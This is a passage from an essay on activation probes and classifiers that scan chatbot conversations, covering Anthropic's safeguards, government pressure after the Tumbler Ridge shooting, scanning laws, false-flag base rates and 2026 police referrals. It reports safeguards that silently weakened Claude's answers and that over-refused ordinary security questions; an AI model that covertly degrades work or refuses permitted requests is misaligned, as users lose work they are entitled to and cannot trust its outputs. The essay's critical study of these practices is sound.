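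This step was announced and argued for, but users had limited ability to refuse it. Carlini and colleagues mentioned no way to decline the probes and did not list what each one detects. Switching to a competitor would only partly avoid monitoring. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, OpenAI released a coding model on the same day with tighter access and its own enhanced monitoring.

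In April Anthropic described how probes monitored Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to vetted partners. Anthropic divided cyber activity into prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms; high-risk uses, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability); and uses it expected to be often harmless, such as searching for vulnerabilities. The probes covered all three groups but blocked nothing. The partners could turn down access, so refusal was more realistic for them than for the general public. Anthropic also announced that it planned to block the prohibited uses and many or most of the high-risk ones in widely available models.

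Claude Fable 5 brought that blocking to the public in June. After a suspension caused by US export controls, the model returned on 1 July with added limits to address government concerns, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic then published a list of what its cyber classifiers, which include a probe, should and should not block. Web scraping, cheating at computer games and scams that involve no malware are outside their scope. Anthropic said the blocking still extended to a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, as a safety margin against disguised attacks.

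The wider margin affects more innocent people but serves the same announced purpose, so it is not function creep. The published list also does well on the test's other points, because it gives reasons for each group and invites criticism. But the list is not a binding commitment, since Anthropic states that the classifiers may change and that it may add or remove prohibited uses.

### A target that users could not see

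The clearest failure of the test was the safeguard against building frontier AI models, which originally weakened Fable's answers without any notice to the user. Anthropic had announced it, but in a system card of more than 300 pages. It had also argued that faster progress at other developers could be dangerous if their safeguards were poor. But users could not see when the safeguard was applied, so they could not refuse it or tell which of their answers it had affected. Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and apologised. It did not say whether a probe or a text classifier detected these requests, so the episode is evidence about how a provider chooses targets but may not be evidence about activation scanning.

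The purpose was also in dispute. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to stop its models from helping competitors. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the motive was probably a mix of safety and competition, both of which he considered legitimate. A safeguard that protects the company's market position still needs a different justification from one that prevents poison gas attacks.

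Anthropic defended the invisible design by pointing to a real problem with visible blocks. Evaders can learn from them which wording failed, so the provider has to block a wider range of requests, which affects more harmless users. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic had expected the effects of this one to fall mainly on fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz accepted this reasoning but argued that secrecy did more harm than good, because far more people would start to wonder whether every odd answer was sabotage. The worry is reasonable, since people outside the company cannot check that a secret safeguard is as narrow as the company says.

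Willison welcomed the move to make the safeguard visible but wrote that he would rather Anthropic had dropped this category of refusals altogether.

### The slippery slope

Critics of scanning often argue that a narrow scan is dangerous because it will lead to a broad one. This argument is only as strong as its explanation of how the narrow scan makes the broad one more likely. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh described several ways a first step can make the next more likely, and three of them fit activation scanning.

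One cause of function creep is the low cost of adding to an existing system. A city that has already paid for street cameras can add face recognition cheaply, so a proposal that would have been too expensive on its own may now succeed. Anthropic's cyber safeguards followed this path, since Anthropic modelled them on its system for weapons. Another cause is the demand for equal treatment. A provider that scans for nerve agents will have to explain why it does not scan for terrorism, then fraud, and each group of victims has a fair claim to the same protection. The third cause is a change in attitudes. People tend to treat the existence of a practice as evidence that it is acceptable, and users who are used to one probe may hardly notice when more are added.

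In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect with a team of cars cost the police $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker used for 28 days cost about $0.36 an hour, more than 700 times less. They argued that expense had once protected people whom the police had no strong reason to follow. They proposed that courts treat a tenfold fall in cost as a sign that a new technique violates reasonable expectations of privacy. Their rule concerns the police and American constitutional law, so it does not bind a chatbot company. But expense gives chatbot users little protection too, because a provider saves almost nothing by leaving a probe out.

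When Google announced that a model on its phones would listen to calls for signs of a scam, Green warned that the technology could grow into something more invasive. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi (2024), in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI*, called this a slippery-slope fallacy and asked for evidence of actual changes in policy. He pointed out that spam filters had scanned email on people's own computers for decades. In his view, Apple's plan was dangerous because it included reporting to Apple and the police from the start.

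Kobeissi's reassurance depends on the results staying on the device, so it does not cover a probe on a provider's server, where the provider can use the flags as it likes. But his demand for evidence is fair. Between January and June, Anthropic went from describing a probe for weapons of mass destruction to describing safeguards against building a rival AI model. That is a quick expansion, but Anthropic disclosed each step and has not confirmed that the later safeguards use activations. None of these targets concerns political or religious views.

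### Whether a company can keep to a narrow list

A provider can reply that function creep is not inevitable. It can publish a narrow list of targets and keep to it, and it has a financial reason to do so, because false positives annoy paying customers. There is some evidence for this. Mowshowitz estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries triggered Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. Anthropic later narrowed its biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests would trigger it, which shows that scanning can contract as well as expand.

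This pressure works only on scans that customers notice. A biologist will complain if a probe blocks her question, but not if it silently records a score, however often it is wrong. Commercial pressure also protects large groups of customers more than small ones. Banks and security firms can take valuable contracts elsewhere, while a provider would lose very little money if it drove away a few hundred activists. Scanning for some targets is also profitable, since a company that stops competitors from learning from its model may gain more than it loses from false positives.

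A published list of probes helps with all of these problems if it includes those that only monitor as well as those that block. Customers could hold the company to the list, especially if their contracts required notice before any addition. The reversal in June depended on this kind of disclosure. The safeguard affected so little traffic, and gave so little visible sign of interference, that users would probably not have discovered it if Anthropic had left it out of the system card.

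## State pressure to widen what is detected

A provider that scans for a narrow list of targets may still have to widen it if a government insists. A government can require scanning by law, demand data the provider has stored, make the provider liable for harms it failed to prevent, or pressure it informally. Only the first directly requires the provider to look for something, but the others can also change what it looks for and whom it tells.

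China already has a mandate covering chatbots. Its national cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* in 2024, and regulators use the requirements when deciding whether a public chatbot may launch. Providers must check what users type with keyword lists, text classifiers or similar tools, and must suspend service to anyone who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Prohibited material includes incitement to subvert state power.

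After an arson attack killed five people in Denver in 2020, detectives had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for the Google accounts that had searched for the address of the house. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Governments already request chatbot records, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. If a provider also stored probe scores, police could ask for every account that had scored above 0.8 on a particular subject. A provider that discards its scores cannot answer that request from its records.

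The clearest examples of liability and informal pressure come from a school shooting in Canada.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

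O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police published her name.

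After the shooting, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the system had flagged graphic descriptions of gun violence and that several reviewers had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*). In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities.

O'Leary's letter is dated 26 February, two days after Solomon and three other ministers met the company. It is a well-documented case of informal pressure, because O'Leary wrote that the meeting had made clear that Canadians expected further action. No law required the commitments in the letter. OpenAI promised the Canadian police a direct contact, as the ministers had requested. It also promised to improve its detection of banned users who return and to periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use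 to detect potential violence. Lowering those thresholds would flag more conversations without any change to the official list of targets.

Not all of the change was due to the ministers. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago" and had already made them more flexible. Under the revised criteria, it would have reported the account. The letter gives no exact date for the revision, so it is unclear how much of it came before the shooting.

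OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, made the looser standard public. OpenAI refers a user when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but the user need not have mentioned a target, a method or a time. The Canadian government's online safety bill, C-34, points towards a broader standard still:

| Standard | When the police should be told |
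|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | The company identifies credible and imminent planning |
| OpenAI, 2026 | There is a credible risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
| Bill C-34, subject for guidelines | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person |

The third row contains no requirement that the violence be imminent, although the regulator that writes the guidelines could add one.

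OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the number cannot show whether the looser criteria increased referrals. OpenAI also did not say how many led to arrests. At the same time, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user appeared to fixate on violence, and that the company might suspend the account if this happened repeatedly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reported that the new measures would start within weeks. Fixation is a broader category than planning and harder to distinguish from grief, fear or an interest in true crime.

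None of this is known to involve activation scanning. O'Leary refers only to an "automated system". OpenAI's April policy lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known material), blocklists and "other monitoring systems". A probe is a classifier, so the list does not rule one out, but OpenAI does not mention activations. The case does show how a government can influence a company once a scanner and its human reviewers have found something.

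### The lawsuits and the case for a duty to report

Seven lawsuits on behalf of victims' families became public in April, and 30 more plaintiffs, including staff and students from the school, followed in September. British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended a referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that management refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," it says in the filing, quoted in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026).

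The province wants damages and, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Such an order would turn a case about one attack into a rule covering all users. The claims are unproven. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. The province's argument leaves open what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

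The strongest argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI had already looked, and requiring a company to pass on a threat its staff have read does not require it to read anything else. Without such a duty, executives with a commercial interest in their users' trust decide in private whether to warn strangers. Many American states already place a similar duty on therapists, even though confidentiality is far more central to their work.

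A lawsuit can compensate families only after an attack. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes Bill C-34 as an alternative to leaving parents to sue once their children are dead or harmed. British Columbia wants stronger measures than the bill contains, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

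### The civil-liberties objection

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist set out the main objection in March, before the government introduced Bill C-34. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way* (Geist, 2026) compares a chatbot conversation to a private message, an email or a search, because normally only the user and the provider see it. An earlier online harms bill exempted private messages and did not require companies to search proactively for most harmful content. The government had added these protections after heavy criticism of a 2021 proposal for monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Geist argued that extending the law to chatbots would undo those protections and encourage companies to report too much.

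A vague reporting duty gives companies good reason to report too much. If a company reports a novelist by mistake, most of the harm falls on the novelist, but if it fails to report a murderer, the company may face lawsuits and fines. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, says that fines under the bill could be up to 3% of global revenue and predicts that companies will monitor and disclose more as a result.

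A duty to report only what a company knows avoids part of Geist's objection, but it may not stay that limited. Suppose one provider scans for threats and finds a thousand alarming conversations a month. It has to judge each one and may be sued over any it gets wrong. A competitor that does not scan has nothing to report. The duty therefore penalises the more careful provider, and after an attack involving the competitor's chatbot, legislators would probably demand scanning as well.

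Bill C-34, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), as introduced on 10 June, states that nothing in the proposed Digital Safety Act requires a company to search proactively for harmful content. As an exception, regulations may require technology to stop people uploading child sexual abuse material, and this could apply to chatbots. A new regulator would have to publish guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, but the bill does not explicitly require companies to notify them.

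Another clause makes the protection less clear. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. To comply, a provider must check every conversation for such intentions. It could train the chatbot itself to recognise them and respond, so that no other system needs to score the user and nobody else needs to find out, or it could use a probe and keep the scores. The bill does not specify which method to use, although they affect privacy very differently. Its exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services but does not mention chatbots.

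The bill was still before a House of Commons committee in early December 2026. Department of Justice Canada's legal assessment, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the constitutional rights the bill engages.

A second Canadian bill, C-22, concerns access to data rather than the detection of threats. The Canadian Constitution Foundation's *Bill C-22 increases risk of surveillance state, government spying* warns that the bill would make providers of electronic services build technical capabilities for police and intelligence access, a description broad enough to cover a chatbot. Apple faced a comparable demand in the UK and, as LexBlog notes, stopped offering its strongest cloud storage encryption there rather than build a way for the government to access the data. This worked because the feature was optional and its encryption prevented Apple from reading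 the data. A chatbot provider that can already read its users' conversations has no similar feature to withdraw.

### Scanning laws in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation on child sexual abuse material that would let authorities order hosting and messaging services to look for known images, new images and the grooming of children. Opponents called the plan "Chat Control", because an order to an end-to-end encrypted messenger would in practice have required client-side scanning. The European Parliament voted in November 2023 to limit the orders to specific suspects or groups and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states, dropped compulsory detection from its position and favoured making voluntary scanning permanently lawful. The two institutions then had to negotiate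 a final text.

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, so messaging and email services needed permission to scan them voluntarily. A temporary exemption from 2021, known as the interim derogation, let these services scan for child sexual abuse. The EU extended the exemption once, to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed extending it by two more years. Without an exemption, a messaging company that scans voluntarily needs another legal basis or risks breaking the directive.

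Neither measure fits an ordinary chatbot well. The derogation covers services that people use to communicate with one another, and someone asking ChatGPT a question isn't doing that. A chatbot provider therefore probably never needed the derogation to run a probe, though the GDPR still applies. The proposed regulation also covers companies that store material at users' request. That might include a chatbot that keeps uploaded files and old conversations, but the drafters had cloud storage and social networks in mind. These rules are more likely to apply to a messenger with a built-in assistant, because the conversations between its users are clearly communications.

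Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 goes further on paper, allowing the regulator, Ofcom, to require a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse content, including in private messages. The Internet Society notes that for terrorist content the power covers only public posts. Before issuing an order, Ofcom must obtain an expert report and decide that the order is necessary and proportionate. The technology must also meet accuracy standards approved by ministers, on which Ofcom consulted between December 2024 and March 2025. While the bill was before Parliament, the government said Ofcom would use the power on private messages only where technically feasible.

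The Internet Society urged Ofcom not to accredit client-side scanning. It argued that error rates rise as scanners move from detecting known images to detecting new ones, and then to judging whether a conversation is grooming. A probe also judges a conversation by its meaning, so the argument about error rates applies to probes whether or not the traffic is encrypted.

Section 121 applies to search services and to services on which users share content with one another. Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that these include some chatbots, such as those that search several websites or let users share chatbots they have made. A chatbot that only talks to one person and does not search the web fell outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would apply the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties could encourage providers to scan, but they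 are different from a section 121 notice that orders them to use a particular technology.

### Why American law favours voluntary scanning

The US Constitution gives police and prosecutors a reason to avoid compelling scans. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a company that searches its own service on its own initiative, so police may generally examine, without a warrant, what the company gives them, as long as they look no further than the company did. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), after employees of a delivery company had opened a damaged parcel and found white powder.

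The rule changes if the company acts for the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal regulations required railways to carry out some drug tests on staff and permitted others. The Supreme Court held that even the optional tests were subject to the Fourth Amendment, because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results. It upheld the tests as reasonable. A compelled scan is therefore not automatically unlawful, but a court would have to decide whether searching every user without a warrant or suspicion is reasonable. If the court decides it is not, it may exclude the evidence from a prosecution.

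*United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court ruling on email scanning, shows how the doctrine works online. AOL's filter identified one image attached to an email as known child abuse material. AOL sent the email to NCMEC, the national clearing house for such reports, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The court held that NCMEC was a governmental body or agent and had searched further than AOL. It did not hold that AOL was a government agent.

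In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four attachments to known images, and Google reported them without anyone at the company opening the files. A police officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled that this violated the Fourth Amendment, since the officer learned more from the images than Google had from the match. Other federal appeals courts have been more willing to let the police open files without a warrant after a match.

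By the reasoning in *Wilson*, the police would learn even less from a probe's score than from a match, because the score does not point to a known file. If a provider reported an account based on a score alone, officers who then read the conversation would be learning almost everything for the first time and would probably need a warrant. But once employees have read a conversation, as OpenAI's reviewers do before a referral, the police can more easily argue that they are only repeating a private search. The doctrine thus gives the authorities a reason to want companies' staff to read more.

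Federal law on child abuse material fits this pattern, because it requires online companies to report such material when they know about it but expressly does not require them to search for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), an appeals court found that this reporting duty did not make Yahoo and Facebook government agents, because they had investigated for their own reasons. A law ordering chatbot companies to run a probe for terrorism would be much harder to defend on that ground. Informal requests fall in between, and *Skinner* suggests that strong government encouragement can be enough for the Constitution to apply.

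This gives users only limited protection. Its usual remedy is to exclude evidence from a criminal trial, which does not help someone who has lost an account. It also offers little protection to most foreigners living abroad and does not restrain other governments.

### What states that censor have done with scanning

In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, tested whether WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, uses foreign users' files to censor users in China. WeChat blocks politically sensitive files sent to accounts registered in mainland China, but accounts registered elsewhere appeared to be exempt. The researchers sent sensitive images and documents between foreign accounts, then checked whether the same files reached accounts registered in China. WeChat blocked files that had previously circulated only among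 the foreign accounts. It had evidently analysed those files and added their fingerprints to the blacklist for users in China.

The foreign users would have noticed nothing, because their own files arrived as usual. WeChat's public policies did not explain the practice to them. The experiment could show that the company analysed the files, but not whether it reported their senders.

Another Citizen Lab report from 2020, *Censored Contagion*, documents how fast targets can change. On 31 December 2019, a day after doctors in Wuhan tried to warn colleagues about a new illness, the Chinese live-streaming platform YY added 45 terms about it to its blacklist. On WeChat, the researchers found 516 blocked combinations of keywords related to the coronavirus between 1 January and 15 February 2020. Some covered criticism of the government, but others covered neutral information about the disease.

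These systems relied on keywords and file fingerprints, which are much cruder than a probe. They are good evidence of what a state can do when companies need its permission to operate, but weaker evidence about countries where companies can challenge orders in court and publish what the government asked for. The WeChat study still gives users in those countries reason to worry, because a company that accepts a censor's demands in one market can use traffic from another to meet them.

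### Whether probes make compulsion more likely

A company that already runs a probe can no longer tell a government that scanning is impossible. When the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone in 2016, Apple could argue that the necessary software did not exist and that writing it would be an unreasonable burden. A chatbot provider with a probe for cyberattacks could add one for drug sales or separatism with little work.

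However, text classifiers had already removed most of this defence. A provider can often get a usable classifier for a new target the same day, without any training examples, by giving a language model a written description of the target. China's chatbot requirements name keywords and classification models and do not depend on activations. OpenAI's system had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the attack, and the governments that later pressed the company were mainly concerned with what it had done after the flag.

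Probes make the most difference by making scanning cheaper. Anthropic's first text classifiers would have increased its computing bill by roughly a quarter. A company could plausibly fight an order to spend that much, and a regulator that has to show proportionality, as Ofcom does, would have to take the expense seriously. Anthropic estimates that its system with a probe adds only 1%, and an expense that small is a weak objection to a measure that the government says will save children. Probes would therefore matter most to smaller providers that could not afford to run a text classifier on everything, and to governments that want every conversation scanned instead of a sample.

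Probes would also matter where a provider stores no text. With no records to demand, a government might instead order the provider to scan conversations as they happen and report the results. A text classifier could do the same work, but a probe uses little enough compute to run continuously on all traffic.

There is little direct evidence that states have pressed providers to change their probes. The closest case is Claude Fable 5, which returned in July with extra limits meant to address the US government's concerns, but it is not known whether those limits changed the model's cyber probe. The government was concerned about what the model could help people do, and blocking a reply was enough to address that concern.

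A government can use a detector's score to identify a user only if someone links the score to an account, keeps or reads the conversation, and passes the result on. OpenAI already had all of this in place when the Canadian ministers summoned it, whichever detector it was using. If a provider's probe can only block replies and its scores are not kept, a government would first have to make the provider build a reporting system. That is a larger demand than asking for a lower threshold, and harder to keep secret.

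## False accusations

A probe that gives a harmless question a high score has misclassified a piece of text. This error becomes a false accusation only if someone then treats the user as a wrongdoer. Apple designed its photo scan to end in a report to NCMEC, so its critics had little need to distinguish the error from the accusation. A chatbot provider can stop well short of a report, and the harm from a wrong flag depends mostly on how far the provider goes in acting on it.

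### What a wrong flag can cost

The mildest consequence of a false accusation is a refusal. A parent who asks about bleach and ammonia doesn't get an answer, but can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Storage is less visible and usually worse, because somebody can misread a stored conversation months later. If an employee reads it, a stranger knows what the user wrote, even if the company later corrects the mistake. A banned user loses the account, old conversations and perhaps a tool needed for work. Referral to the police is the gravest step because the company can't take it back, and the police then decide whether to search a home or make an arrest.

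This ranking of harms does not hold for everyone. A nurse who urgently needs to know how much of a drug is fatal may suffer more from a refusal than from a stored chat. Still, the ranking matters for judging error rates, because a provider can defend a detector whose flags are usually wrong if a flag only blocks an answer, but not if it leads to a call to the police.

### Why most flags can be wrong

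Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot handles 100 million exchanges, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. The 0.05% figure is borrowed from the share of traffic that Anthropic's system flagged in its trial. A second check then passes on 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
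|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the probe | 900 | about 50,000 | 1.8% |
| After the second check | 810 | about 500 | 62% |

The last column is the share of exchanges in each row that are actually harmful. The probe wrongly flags only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges, but more than 98 of every 100 flags are wrong because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one.

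The result depends heavily on the base rate, which in this example is a guess. If 100,000 of the exchanges were harmful instead of 1,000, the same probe's precision would be 64%. A provider that scans for something common, such as rude language, can therefore trust its flags far more than one that scans for something rare, such as discussion of nerve agents.

Before any scan, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to about 100,000. A flag multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, 0.9 / 0.0005 = 1,800, which brings them to about 1 to 56. If the second check confirms the flag, it multiplies the odds by another 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which brings them to about 1.6 to 1, a 62% probability that the exchange is harmful.

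The second multiplication assumes that the two detectors' mistakes are independent, meaning that among harmless exchanges, a mistake by the probe does not make a mistake by the second check any more likely. This is a strong assumption. A provider would normally measure the 1% on harmless exchanges in general, but the only harmless exchanges the second check receives are those the probe has wrongly flagged, which are not a random sample. Many will be about poisons, weapons or computer break-ins, and whatever raised the probe's score may also mislead the second check.

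### Who gets flagged by mistake

Google's tests show how uneven the errors are. Kramár and colleagues measured how often their selected probe flagged several kinds of harmless material, and did the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, their second-stage language model:

| Harmless material | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests with very long codebases attached | 1.2% | 0.7% |
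| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The short security questions included requests to explain how a famous data breach happened or to check code for weaknesses, and questions from people on training platforms. The longer conversations imitated an attacker who builds up to a harmful request over several turns, but the harmful request never came. The set of longer conversations was probably small. Every percentage Kramár and colleagues give for it is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the probe flagged seven of 61 conversations.

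Both detectors did far worse on security talk than on ordinary prompts, so the independence assumption looks doubtful. Suppose all the false flags in the example were harmless security talk, and the second check also flagged 14% to 20% of them instead of 1%. Both checks would then flag 7,000 to 10,000 harmless exchanges, and precision would be 7% to 10% instead of 62%. Precision could be even lower, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rates cover all the harmless security material, not just the part the probe got wrong. However, Anthropic's researchers found that their probe and text classifier disagreed more often than two text classifiers did, so at least some of the mistakes in such a pair should differ.

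The probe is not meant to work alone. At an error rate of 0.7%, it would wrongly flag 700,000 of 100 million ordinary exchanges, and about one flag in 800 would be correct. Google has not published the threshold or the error rate of the probe it actually runs.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted the higher error rates on security talk. They weighted a false flag on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on harmless security talk, explaining that attacks are very rare and that they almost never want to call an ordinary prompt malicious.

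This makes sense if the aim is to keep the total number of false flags down. Among a million harmless prompts, 10,000 of them about security, the probe would wrongly flag about 670 of the security prompts and about 6,900 of the others at the measured rates. The other prompts would draw about ten times as many false flags in total, though each is only about a tenth as likely to be flagged.

For a person who works in security, the same choice means that about one harmless question in 15 would set off the probe. The weighting therefore disadvantages a minority who can't easily change what they ask about. According to the paper's list of datasets, the data used to choose the threshold contained no harmless security questions, so the weight given to such questions affected only the later comparison of finished probes, not the threshold.

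A probe may respond to how alarming a request sounds. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on four open-weight models with a set of 450 prompts called XSTest. Many of the prompts come in pairs that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes clearly outperformed classifiers that used only the words, so they were detecting more than vocabulary.

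Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of everyday instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Their advantage over a simple text classifier also shrank, and in one model it almost disappeared.

These were small experimental probes at a default threshold, and the labels "toxic" and "harmless" came from another benchmark's automated moderation. A production probe with better training data should make fewer such mistakes. The type of mistake is still informative, because people often say alarming things harmlessly, such as when they write fiction or speak without much thought out of anger or fear.

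Thresholds chosen on one set of prompts also worked poorly on another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the other set, because the probes scored the toxic prompts lower. An error rate measured in the laboratory may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on live traffic, where people's phrasing differs from that in either set.

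Something similar can happen when a company replaces a model and keeps the old probe. Tsatsos applied the probes unchanged to later models built from the same four models. Their AUROC hardly changed, so they still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. But on one group of successors they flagged between 38% and 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts, up from between 29% and 42%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if every score rises by the same amount, it stays the same while more prompts cross the threshold. A provider that checks only the ranking after an upgrade could miss a large rise in false flags.

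### Waiting for more than one flag

Apple's design protected users against accusations based on chance errors by ignoring the first 29 or so matches. A chatbot provider could similarly bar staff from reading any conversation until an account had collected several flags.

Suppose an ordinary user has 1,000 harmless exchanges in a year, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag. If false flags are independent, the user has about a 39% chance of getting at least one, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of getting five or more. A threshold of five flags would therefore protect nearly all such users from false accusations.

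A threshold on the number of flags would not protect someone whose job is to test computer systems by attacking them. At the 6.7% false-positive rate that Google measured on security questions, 1,000 harmless questions would produce about 67 flags. Apple could rely on a threshold because it expected false matches to occur by chance, regardless of who owned the photos. A probe's false flags depend on what a person asks about, so counting them singles out people who keep asking about a sensitive subject, whether or not they mean any harm.

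Waiting for more flags before acting is also risky, because a single complete answer about making a nerve agent could be enough to do damage. A provider could block the reply at the first flag and still wait for more before letting an employee read anything. But to count flags, it would have to keep a record for each account, which some customers want to avoid.

In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* what can happen without such a threshold. A father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the pictures to his Google account. Google closed the account two days later and reported him to NCMEC. The police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos, and concluded that no crime had occurred. The investigator had been unable to reach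 him because he had lost his phone number and email address along with his account. He sent Google the police report, but Google stood by its decision to close the account.

Google's detector was an image classifier that ran on its servers and was trained to recognise abuse in new pictures. Apple's system would not have reported these photos, because they were not on any list of known images, and a handful of matches would have been too few to open any voucher. A probe also works without a list, so it is closer to Google's classifier.

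### The police referrals of 2026

Several people came to police attention in 2026 because of what they had typed to a chatbot. Reports of these cases describe automated monitoring followed by human review, but don't specify whether a probe, a text classifier or something else made the first flag. The cases still show what happens to people after a flag of any kind.

A woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and the company informed the police, who arrested her. She now faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) adds, based on press accounts of the arrest report, that she had also written about getting a new gun. According to the sheriff,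 she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

A court would have to decide whether she meant it, and may also have to decide whether writing to Claude counts as sending a threat. Florida's law on written threats covers writing sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". Few people would say this covers a diary in a drawer, but it arguably covers a chat with Claude, only because Anthropic's employees can read it. If a court accepted this reasoning, the company's review process would have helped make private writing a crime.

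In August a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and intended to kill Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and Brinsa notes that he had not been arrested or charged by 4 September. Because the threat was against its own chief executive, Anthropic had good reason to be careful but was a poor judge of whether the man was joking.

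The Brazilian case had more serious consequences. According to the police, a 36-year-old farmer spent about two months writing to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and killing himself. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that OpenAI told the FBI, which contacted the Brazilian authorities. State police received the case on 16 June and arrested him three days later, the day before the date by which they believe he planned to act. A court released him on 13 August, after 54 days, because the police were taking too long to finish their investigation. The court did not clear him, and he has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

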